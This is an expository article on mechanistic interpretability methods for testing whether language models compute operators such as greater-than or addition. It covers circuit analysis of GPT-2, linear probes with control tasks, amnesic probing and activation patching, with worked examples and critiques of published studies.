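# Finding Operators in Trained Language Models with Probing, Patching and Circuit Discovery

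## Components, circuits and what would count as an operator

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs in terms of the network's parts. Its findings often attribute a function to a part, such as a head that copies a name, a layer that negates a concept, or a group of neurons that adds two numbers. Such a claim implies both that the part matters for the model's behaviour and that it performs the stated function, but the evidence often shows only that the part matters.

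An operator is a function with specified arguments, domain and output, such as "not", "filter" or "add", that the model supposedly computes internally. To test whether it does, a researcher needs names for the model's parts and an exact definition of the function.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are chunks of characters from a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, splits the year 1732 into "17" and "32" but keeps 1700 whole, because round years appear more often in text. An embedding matrix then turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

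From there on, every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own; each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have written. A researcher can therefore remove or replace one term in the sum without changing the others, and much of what follows depends on this.

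Each layer has two stages. In the first, several attention heads run in parallel and move information between token positions. A head multiplies the stream at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the current position's query with an earlier position's key gives a score for that earlier position, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from, which depends on the queries and keys, is separable from what it moves, which depends on the values and output matrix. So a researcher can establish that a head always attends to the start year in a sentence without knowing what it writes to the stream.

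The other stage is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on one position at a time. It expands the stream into a larger set of numbers, the neurons, passes each through a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. Information from earlier tokens can reach it only through heads. MLP blocks have been harder to interpret than heads, so Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP block of 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads.

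After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Researchers usually reduce the logits to a single number, the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", it might be the logit of "France" minus the logit of "Italy". The logit difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so a difference of 3 means "France" is about twenty times as likely as "Italy". Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the difference. It also doesn't measure how likely the two answers are compared with other tokens, so it can be large even when the model gives both answers a tiny probability.

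A component is any part of the network that a researcher can single out and change: a head, an MLP block, a neuron, or a direction in the space of activations (the values the network computes on a given input). A circuit is a set of components, together with the connections between them, that reproduces a chosen behaviour of the model. Researchers study circuits because, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, a description of what a model represents at one point leaves out how later layers combine and transform it. The connections are part of the definition because a list of heads cannot distinguish two circuits that connect the same components differently, as Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*.

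### Writing a claim down: "greater than"

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) show in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* what it takes to state an operator. They prompted GPT-2 small with sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and looked at the two digits it predicted next. The model is now old, but their claim about it is precise enough to dispute.

The proposed operator takes two arguments, the start year's last two digits YY and a candidate ending y, and returns "yes" when y is greater than YY. The model expresses this by giving the "yes" candidates more probability than the others. The domain is narrower than "greater than" suggests, covering only one sentence template, 120 nouns for things that have a duration, centuries from 11 to 17 and start years from 02 to 98. Most of these limits come from the tokenizer. A year such as 1700 is a single token in ordinary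 text, so "17" followed by "00" never appears in GPT-2's input, and a test that counted "00" as a possible answer would measure a quirk of the vocabulary. Hanna and colleagues also wanted every sentence to have at least one right and one wrong ending, so they excluded start years at both ends of the century. They advise others to treat choosing a dataset as choosing what the claim is about.

A logit difference between two tokens suits this task badly because a start year of 32 has 67 correct endings. Hanna and colleagues used the probability difference, which is the total probability on years after the start year minus the total on all other years. It ranges from −1 to 1. GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 sentences, and its most likely ending was always valid.

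Several functions other than "greater than" would also score well on the probability difference. For example, a model that always answered 99 would score a perfect 1 for every start year in the domain. Hanna and colleagues anticipated this and added a second measure, the probability of the year just after YY minus that of the year just before it. A constant answer of 99 scores zero on this measure for nearly every start year. GPT-2 scored 0.06, which is small but enough to show that its output depends on YY.

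Another candidate is "greater than, but not by much". GPT-2's probabilities fall off about 15 to 20 years after the start year, plausibly because wars and pilgrimages in its training text rarely lasted longer. The probability difference doesn't capture this drop because it adds up the probabilities of all later years, however they are distributed. Judging by its outputs, the model computes something closer to "a plausible end year" than to a simple greater-than comparison.

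A third rival is that the model favours numbers larger than the last one it saw, whatever the sentence asks for. This differs from the proposal only on sentences outside the domain. In the original template, the start comes before the end, so both make the same predictions for every start year. Hanna and colleagues separated them by changing the sentence. When the sentence was "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", or gave a span of years BC, the right answer was a smaller number, but GPT-2 still predicted larger ones, using the same circuit. When it was "17YY is smaller than 17", larger numbers would have been right, but GPT-2 repeated YY and relied on other heads and MLP blocks. The comparison may well be real, then, but GPT-2 applies it in some sentences where it shouldn't and fails to apply it in another where it should, so a claim that it "understands which year comes later"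 would be false.

GPT-2 might still be using a lookup table, having memorised which endings come after each start year. Over two-digit numbers, such a table gives exactly the same answers as a comparison, so no prompt from that domain can distinguish them. Any difference would be in how the model reaches the answer. Hanna and colleagues left the question open and suspected something in between.

### Same answers, same responses, same steps

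Two computations are functionally equivalent, in the weakest sense, when they give the same outputs for the same inputs over a stated domain. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) make this testable by requiring the proposed program and the network to agree with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, where ε is an error rate that the researcher reports. The claim includes both the distribution and ε, so a test on the 10,000 war-and-dynasty sentences is evidence about the operator only on sentences of that kind.

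Behavior alone determines little about the inside of a network, as He, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of hidden units in each network that carries the answer, meaning that copying those units' values from a run on another input makes the output follow that other input more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. They also paired a network containing loops with a simple one-way chain whose outputs match it exactly at the moment of response. Input–output trials can't tell the two apart, however many are run, but a recording from one interior unit separates them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

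A stronger sense of equivalence requires that the two computations also respond alike to changes made inside them. The obvious algorithm for the year task stores YY, then favours every ending above the stored value. If a researcher overwrites the stored value with 01, the algorithm will favour every ending above 01. The network should do the same when the researcher replaces the activations that carry YY with the corresponding activations from a sentence about 1701. This test is much harder to pass by luck, because the altered network is in a state that no ordinary prompt produces.

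Hanna and colleagues used replacements of this kind to find their circuit. They reran the model with the start year changed to 01, fed the resulting activations into one path at a time, and kept the paths where this lowered the probability difference. Working backwards from the logits, they found a circuit made up of the last four MLP blocks (8 to 11, counting from 0) and seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9. When the true start year reached the output only along the circuit's paths, with 01 everywhere else, the probability difference was 0.727, about 89% of the intact model's. When they reversed this, giving the circuit 01 and the rest of the model the true year, it fell to −0.366. A negative value fits the algorithm fairly well, because a circuit that receives 01 and favours endings within a couple of decades of it will mostly produce years that are too early. But the score shows only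 that the output moved in the right direction. Hanna and colleagues did not compare the output, ending by ending, with what the algorithm predicts for 01.

The most demanding sense requires each stage of the proposed program to correspond to some stage of the network, with matching intermediate values. Palumbo and colleagues make this a separate requirement because a description can get the final answer right using steps the network does not perform, and because small mismatches add up. For example, if each of a program's ten steps is wrong on a different 2% of inputs, the final output can be wrong on 20% of them. Matching values are not sufficient, because a researcher may be able to read the expected quantity out of the network at the expected place even if nothing later uses it.

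In the year task, Hanna and colleagues found the start years laid out in order along a curve in the stream that enters the MLP blocks. The curve could serve as the stored value that a comparison needs, but deleting the dimensions that contain it hardly changed performance. When they erased everything about YY that a linear method can extract from the heads' output, the probability difference fell only from 0.817 to 0.647. The curve may still play some part, but these deletions give little reason to call it the step the comparison depends on.

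### Taking part and playing a role

In the same circuit, evidence that a component matters can fall far short of evidence that it performs function F. Hanna and colleagues multiplied each MLP block's output by the unembedding matrix, a technique known as the logit lens, which shows the tokens that the output would favour if it went straight to the logits. Blocks 9 and 10 favour exactly the years above YY, and block 11 favours roughly the first fifty of them. Block 8 has no such pattern, yet performance dropped by 14% when they replaced its direct effect on the logits with its effect for the year 01, and by 39% when they replaced its effect through the later blocks. These results are good evidence that MLP 8 takes part in the year task, but not that it computes greater-than. Ranking components by importance would not have revealed this difference.

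Mechanistic Validity, an unsigned web guide to judging claims about circuits, makes central the distinction between showing that a component belongs to a circuit and showing what it does there. Its page *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* describes inferring the second from the first as the most common silent overclaim in the field, one that papers typically make in a single sentence by giving the head a name. If the only evidence is that altering the head changed the output, a name such as "name-mover head" is a hypothesis about what the head does.

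A claim about a component's role needs more evidence than a claim that the behaviour depends on it. Breaking anything on the only path between input and output will ruin the behaviour, but as Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* points out, such a bottleneck is necessary for every computation that runs through it and implements none of them in particular. A role claim also covers inputs that nobody has tried. Saying that a head performs F predicts what it will do when the arguments or the sentence change, and when the task calls for something other than F. Mechanistic Validity therefore asks whether the head's weights have the structure F requires, whether the head plays no part in tasks that do not involve F, and whether the label yields predictions that someone can test separately. These are sensible demands rather than a settled standard, because how best to describe what a component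 does is still an open problem. Some researchers already build them into their procedure. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) instructs its agents to assume no role in advance and to assign a label only after a causal or behavioural test of the hypothesis behind it.

Whether a component can count as an operator also depends on its size. Each neuron in an MLP block has a fixed pattern of effects on the logits, and its activation only scales that pattern. The set of correct endings changes with the start year, so no single neuron can compute greater-than in this way. Hanna and colleagues found that the summed effects of the ten most important neurons in block 10 produce a rough version of greater-than, and that summing the top hundred or two hundred produces a sharper one. A search for a single "greater-than neuron" would therefore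 find only neurons that contribute to the comparison.

If a circuit also works in other sentences, that is limited evidence for a claim about its role. With all connections outside the original circuit disabled, GPT-2 kept 98.8% of its performance on "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" and 88.9% on a sentence about price ranges. It kept only 67.8% on a rising list of years, but this rose to 90.3% when Hanna and colleagues added one more MLP block and two more heads to the circuit. These results are evidence against a mechanism tied to one template, but they don't show whether the blocks compare numbers or retrieve memorised answers.

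A researcher testing an operator claim does best to start by writing down the arguments, the domain, the output and at least one rival explanation that the planned data could rule out. The next step is to check whether the model's activations encode the arguments and the result anywhere. If so, swapping activations between runs locates the places where these values affect the answer, and removing components shows which ones the model can do without. Only then is it worth assembling the remaining components into a circuit and scoring it against the full model. The researcher can next compare the circuit with a proposed algorithm step by step, and then move the supposed operator into a prompt that asks for something else to see whether it still performs the same operation. The last step is to look for rivals again, because they now include other circuits and algorithms that pass the same tests.

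## Probing for what an activation contains

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a label from a model's activations, without changing the model. If a probe can predict from the activations at some point in the model whether a prompt calls for addition or subtraction, those activations contain information about the operator. This is a natural first test of an operator claim, because a component that adds in some prompts and subtracts in others must receive input that distinguishes the two.

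### Setting up a probe

The researcher chooses a layer and a token position, runs the model on many prompts and saves the activation h there for each one. For arithmetic, two natural positions are the operator token and the last token before the answer, where the model must already have the information it needs to produce it. Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer because they don't know in advance at which layer the information appears.

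The label can be the requested operator, one of its arguments or its result. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) labels the steps of solutions to school maths problems as addition, subtraction or multiplication, while *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) probes for carries and for the digits of the result. Probing for results needs particular care because a linear probe can itself add. If an activation encodes the numbers 3 and 4 linearly, the probe's weights can sum them and predict 7 even if the model has not added them.

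The standard linear probe, in the notation of Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, is

p(y | h) = softmax(Ah + b).

The matrix A has one row per label, and each row is a direction in activation space. A label's score is the dot product of h with that label's row, plus a constant from b. Training adjusts A and b until the right labels score highest. Linear probes are popular partly because heads and MLP blocks also begin by multiplying the stream by a matrix, so information that a linear probe can extract is easy for them to extract too. But a failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is missing, because it can be present in a form that no linear probe detects. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several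 languages.

Researchers usually train a probe on a random 80% of the examples and measure its accuracy on the rest. When the prompts come from a few templates, the same phrases appear in both sets, which can make the accuracy misleading. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) tested whether models represent rule-based and consequence-based moral reasoning differently. Two classifiers that used only word and phrase frequencies scored 100% on prompts from the training templates, but 50% and 44% on new prompts without the templates' giveaway phrases. The activation probe scored 59% on the new prompts, which is better but not far above chance. Someone probing for "add" should hold out whole templates and vocabularies, for instance by training on "the sum of" and testing on "altogether".

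### How much the probe learns by itself

A probe with enough parameters and training data can learn almost any labelling of its inputs, including a meaningless one. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model, and then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a random tag. Since the tags are random, a probe can succeed at the control task only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control.

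A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The second probe could have scored well largely by memorising, which its accuracy on parts of speech alone wouldn't reveal. Dropout, a common way to restrain probes that randomly disables inputs or units during training, didn't reliably raise selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised it to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

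In an invented example, two operators occur equally often, so guessing scores 0.50. One probe scores 0.95 on the operator and 0.90 on the control, and another scores 0.85 and 0.50. The second probe is better evidence despite its lower accuracy, because its selectivity is 0.35 and the first probe's is 0.05. It did no better than guessing on the control's arbitrary labels, so its 0.85 must depend on something in the activations that correlates with the operator. The first probe can learn almost any labels for these inputs, so it would score about the same if the activations contained little organised information about the operator.

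For arithmetic prompts, a control task could randomly label each pair of numbers "add" or "subtract" and keep that label wherever the pair appears. The control's test prompts must reuse pairs from training, because a probe can't predict a random label for a pair it hasn't seen. With held-out numbers, accuracy on the control would fall to chance and any probe would look selective, so memorisation and generalisation to new numbers need separate tests.

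*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to selectivity on the grounds that Hewitt and Liang's control task is unnatural. A word like "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the ideal control probe only memorises each word's tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74% on the control, which made it look like the least selective probe compared, although other evidence suggested the opposite. Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes of similar design on the same data.

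An untrained network provides another baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of BERT, a 2018 Google language model, after the researchers replaced all its weights with random numbers. Random weights still give different words different activations, and some words are more common in positive reviews. This is a problem for the rule in *Addition in Four Movements*, which treats near-100% probe accuracy at a layer as a sign of a "clear and stable representation" there. If the same probe did nearly as well on a randomised copy of the model, the score would mostly reflect the input text.

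### Keeping the probe away from surface form

Neither baseline rules out a confound in the prompts. If every subtraction problem contains the word "left", a probe can pass both tests by detecting "left". Counterbalancing addresses this by arranging the prompts so that surface features no longer predict the label. For example, 5 + 3 and 10 − 2 both give 8. If every answer occurs equally often under each operator, a probe cannot infer the operator from the answer. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, used controls that kept the answer string but changed the computation. His probes identified the type of task from selected attention heads with accuracies of 0.76 to 0.93, but the controls showed that the strongest directions in a head's activations sometimes followed surface features instead.

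The operator's name is a surface feature too. A researcher can remove it by using an arbitrary symbol defined by examples. In the question "7 # 3 =", the symbol means addition if the preceding example is "5 # 2 = 7" and subtraction if it is "5 # 2 = 3". The question is identical in both cases, so any difference in the activations at its end must come from the examples.

A probe meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested can respond to the prompt's format instead. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrote ordinary user requests in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, and a standard probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Training on paired prompts that separated format from context cut the figure to 7.2%.

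Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a simpler kind of probe, whose direction is the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on another. Noël kept the task text identical and varied only the wording that presented it as a test or as ordinary use. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Directions from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the correlation between probe score and model size ranged from −0.82 to +0.94 depending on the wording. Testing more wordings can fix this problem, but adding more test items can't.

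Some probes outperform classifiers that see only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities that a request calls for, using 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes averaged 79% on the label that the wording was meant to disguise, against about 62% for three text-only classifiers. Anyone probing for an operator should report text-only scores next to the probe's, since doing so takes little work.

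### Operator precedence in Llama 3.2

Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, tested whether a model represents which of two operations it should carry out first. They wrote 8,547 expressions with three single-digit numbers and two operators, one of them + or − and the other × or ÷, in six arrangements with and without brackets. They kept the 4,401 that Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, answered correctly. At each operator token, they saved the activation before and after the attention heads of layer 0, the first layer, and trained a logistic probe to predict whether that operator comes first or second in the calculation. They report 100% accuracy on the held-out 20% of the data and conclude that the model linearly encodes precedence after attention.

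They report only this figure, not separate accuracies before and after attention, so the experiment's central comparison is missing. Its outcome would have been fairly predictable anyway. Before any attention, the stream at a plus sign is just the embedding of "+", which is the same in every expression because Llama adds information about position inside its attention heads. A probe there can learn only how often "+" comes first. Everything else about the expression has to arrive through attention, so a higher accuracy afterwards would show that context had reached the operator token, but not that the model had worked out the order.

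The perfect score is also puzzling. An operator token can receive information only from earlier tokens, and "2 * 3 + 4" and "2 * (3 + 4)" are identical up to and including the multiplication sign. The activations at that sign must be identical too, yet the multiplication comes first in one expression and second in the other. No probe can label both correctly unless the tokenizer merges the sign with the bracket after it, so either the test set contained few such pairs or the tokenizer merged those characters. In most of the remaining cases, an earlier open bracket is enough to determine the label. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues report no control task and no test on a bracket arrangement missing from training, which would have shown whether the probe had learned more than to detect an earlier bracket.

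They also probed for the intermediate result, such as the 9 in "2 + 3 * 3", and found it linearly decodable right after layer 0. With the logit lens, it appeared as the top token in 64% of expressions, and only in layers 16 to 27. The probe may succeed so early partly because it computes the result from the operands itself.

As evidence that the model uses precedence, they swapped individual dimensions between the activations of the two operator tokens until the model gave the answer for the wrong order, 15 instead of 11 in the same example. This worked "in multiple instances", but they give no success rate. They chose the dimensions that most raised the wrong answer's logit and didn't compare them with random ones. The swap also didn't target the direction the probe had found, so it remains unclear whether the model uses that direction.

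### Removing what the probe found

Amnesic probing addresses that question by deleting the decodable information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the method on BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. To remove a unit-length direction w from an activation h, they replace h with h − (w · h)w, which has no component along w. Other directions may still predict the label, so they train a new linear probe on what is left, remove its directions, and repeat until a probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

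Deleting part of an activation can harm a model's predictions regardless of what that part contained. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final stage to see whether the missing property accounted for the harm. They applied these methods to BERT's last layer, where the intact model identified about 94% of words when they were not masked.

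| Property removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

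The part-of-speech result is the clearest evidence that BERT uses the decoded information, because removing it did far more harm than removing random directions. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but deleting them did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used them in earlier layers. When they hid the words from the model, deleting phrase starts reduced performance by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random directions. Across all six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal, although six is a small sample.

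The grammatical-relation result is much harder to interpret. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly everything, and the random control did almost as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test on three of the properties, and for two of them random removal did more damage than INLP. The paper also tried two methods that remove less from the activations. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for the rest. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the label. For a 45-class version of part of speech, mean projection removed 45 directions instead of 765 and lowered word accuracy to 65%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94%, which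 is much better evidence that BERT uses part of speech.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) trained separate probes to measure how thoroughly an edit changes its target property (completeness) and how little it disturbs another property (selectivity, though not in Hewitt and Liang's sense). They used sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should agree with "boy" and the edit should leave the number of "keys" alone. In BERT's last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers to turn singular into plural instead of erasing number, scored 1.00 and 0.72. Part of the gap may come from the measurement, since every English subject has grammatical number and the checking probes were never trained on an activation without it. Even so, an edit from one real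 value to another is easier to interpret than an erasure. No method was reliable at every layer. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M.

### Readable without being read

An activation can contain information that the model doesn't use. The information may be left over from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, or it may lie along a direction that later components don't read. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found the second case during the training of Pythia-6.9B. A probe could distinguish singular from plural subjects before the model's output reflected the difference, because the probe and the unembedding matrix read along different directions.

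This matters most when several algorithms could explain the same behaviour, since a probe may be able to decode quantities from more than one of them. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave language models sequences generated by a hidden process and probed for the quantities that various algorithms would compute. The predictions of a bigram model, which looks only at the last symbol, were highly decodable even when good prediction required a long memory. In that setting, replacing those predictions in the activations had essentially no effect on the output. When the last symbol was nearly sufficient for good prediction, the same replacement steered the output strongly.

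Deleting a feature can also have little effect even when the model uses it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer models to close nested brackets and could decode the nesting depth. Deleting the depth directions had almost no effect, while blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. But intervening on the queries and keys showed that the depth and distance directions help the model locate the opener. A weak probe result doesn't rule out use either. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, swapping some middle-layer activations changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

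A probe that works on new templates, outperforms its control task and still works after counterbalancing supports the claim that the operator, argument or result can be decoded at that layer and position for prompts of that kind. It doesn't show that the model uses the information there, let alone that the component performs the operation. Quirke found heads with decodable activations that did not transfer the operation when patched into another prompt. To show that the model uses the information, the researcher has to change the activation and check whether the answer changes as expected for that operator.

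## Locating the operator with activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another and measures how the output changes. It can show whether the model uses the information a probe has decoded. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend it over ablation in most situations, mainly because the researcher can choose what differs between the two prompts and hold everything else fixed. The inserted activation also comes from an ordinary prompt, so it tends to disturb the model less than setting the activation to zero would.

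### Three runs and a score

Suppose a model answers 18 to "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" and 77 to "What is the product of 11 and 7?" To find where the model distinguishes the two operations, a researcher needs three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model gets the "sum" prompt and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model gets the "product" prompt and the researcher records its output.
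3. In the patched run, the model gets the "product" prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation, such as a head's output at the last token, with the saved one from the clean run. The model then computes everything downstream as usual.

"Corrupted" is only a label here, since both prompts are ordinary questions. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, score the patch by how much of the gap between the first two runs it closes:

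score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference, in this case the logit of 18 minus the logit of 77. If the clean run gives 3.0, the corrupted run −1.0 and the patched run 2.0, the score is (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75. The patch raises 18 from about a third as likely as 77 to about seven times as likely. A score of 0 means that the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean preference. Scores can fall outside this range; a negative score means that the patch pushed the model further towards 77. If the model barely distinguishes the two prompts, the denominator is close to zero and the score is meaningless.

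The researcher then repeats the third run for other components. As *PatchLens* (2026) notes, a research experiment normally sweeps across layers, positions and prompt pairs instead of reporting a single patch. Some results are certain in advance. If the prompts differ only in the operator token, replacing the whole residual stream at that token before the first layer turns the corrupted run into the clean run, so the score is 1. Replacing the stream at the last token after the last layer also scores 1, because it copies the finished answer. The informative results lie between these two points, where the score falls at the operator token and rises at the last token, because those are the layers where the model moves the information across.

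A patch can raise the score simply by disrupting the model's computation. In the example, a patch that made 18 and 77 equally likely would produce a logit difference of 0 and a score of 0.25, even if it contained no information about addition. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately to see whether the right one became more likely or the wrong one only became less likely.

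Even a valid score of 0.75 supports only the claim that this activation contributes causally to the difference between these two prompts, as measured by this metric and on prompts of this kind. A head could get that score by carrying the word "sum" to the last token, by computing 18, or by copying an 18 that an earlier layer computed. Distinguishing these cases requires more than one kind of prompt pair.

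### Choosing the prompt pair

Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts reveals components that deal with the two people, but not those that make the model answer with a country, because those components do the same thing in both runs. *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, a study of multiple-choice questions, says that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

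For arithmetic, the obvious prompt pairs differ in either the operator or the operands. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) used both kinds on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Stolfo and colleagues wrote six question templates for each of the four basic operations and drew 50 pairs per template, using whole numbers up to 300 because the tokenizer splits larger ones. They then patched the output of each MLP block and each attention layer at every token.

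When only the operands changed, the large effects were in the first MLP block at the operand tokens and, at the last token, in attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLP blocks around layer 20. When only the operator changed, the early effect moved to the operator token and the late effects stayed in the same places. This is consistent with attention moving the operator and operands to the last token, where the MLP blocks compute the result. But changing either the operands or the operator also changes the answer, so a late MLP block with a large effect might hold the operator, the operands or the result.

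No pair of prompts can differ only in the answer, because the same operator and arguments always give the same answer. Stolfo and colleagues instead changed the operands and kept the answer fixed, as in "the sum of 25 and 7" and "the sum of 14 and 18". A component that matters when the answer changes, but matters much less when it doesn't, probably holds the result. With the answer fixed, the effect of the late MLP blocks dropped sharply, and the peak MLP effect moved from layers 19 and 20 to layers 14 to 18. The attention effects peaked at layer 13 with either kind of pair, which suggests that attention carries the operands.

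The size of the drop is hard to interpret because Stolfo and colleagues measured relative changes in probability. When the two questions have different answers, their measure rises if a patch multiplies the small probability of the other question's answer. When the answer is the same, the measure reflects only how much the patch changes a probability that is usually high already. The change in where the effect peaks is better evidence because it doesn't depend on comparing the heights of the two curves.

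Other tasks let researchers change one property of the answer while keeping another fixed. The answer to a multiple-choice question has a letter and content, and *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses separate pairs that swap one or the other. In indirect object identification, another common task, a model has to complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the answer, but also moves the answer from the second name to the first. If the researcher also swaps the first two names, the answer is still "John" but stays in second place. Patching between the original and this version will find components that represent which name is the answer, and miss any that represent only its position.

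Heimersheim and Nanda suggest exploring with small changes like these, because they narrow down what each component tracks. They recommend confirming a finished hypothesis with a wide range of prompts that vary everything it mentions.

### Choices that change the result

Instead of swapping a token, researchers can add random noise to its embedding, which doesn't require a matching prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They restored the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL at the last token of the landmark's name, five adjacent layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with token swaps. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise, so a researcher who used only one method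 could have reached a very different conclusion about where the model recalls facts. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, token swaps gave the sharper peak.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the mechanism it is supposed to reveal, and they have some evidence from the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small. The name mover heads, which copy the answer to the output, normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Token swaps preserved this pattern with the names' roles exchanged, but noise made the heads split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that steer the name movers then gave a score of 1.04 after a token swap and only 0.49 after noise. Token swaps are the better default, with noise as a fallback when no matching token exists.

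The choice of metric also affects the results. Some heads in GPT-2 small lower the right answer's logit, and patching can miss them when the metric is probability. After a token swap, the original answer's probability averaged only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. This is why one of the two known harmful heads went undetected. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005 and probability no longer detected either head, although logit difference still detected both. Probability also distorts the size of positive effects. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

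KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so it can show how much closer a patch brings the whole output to that of the clean run. It doesn't require a chosen wrong answer and it detects harmful components, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the operator. Both papers recommend the logit difference over KL divergence because a head that favours all names, for instance, leaves the logit difference unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda add that computing several metrics takes little extra work. For an operator pair, the natural wrong answer is the one the other operator would give.

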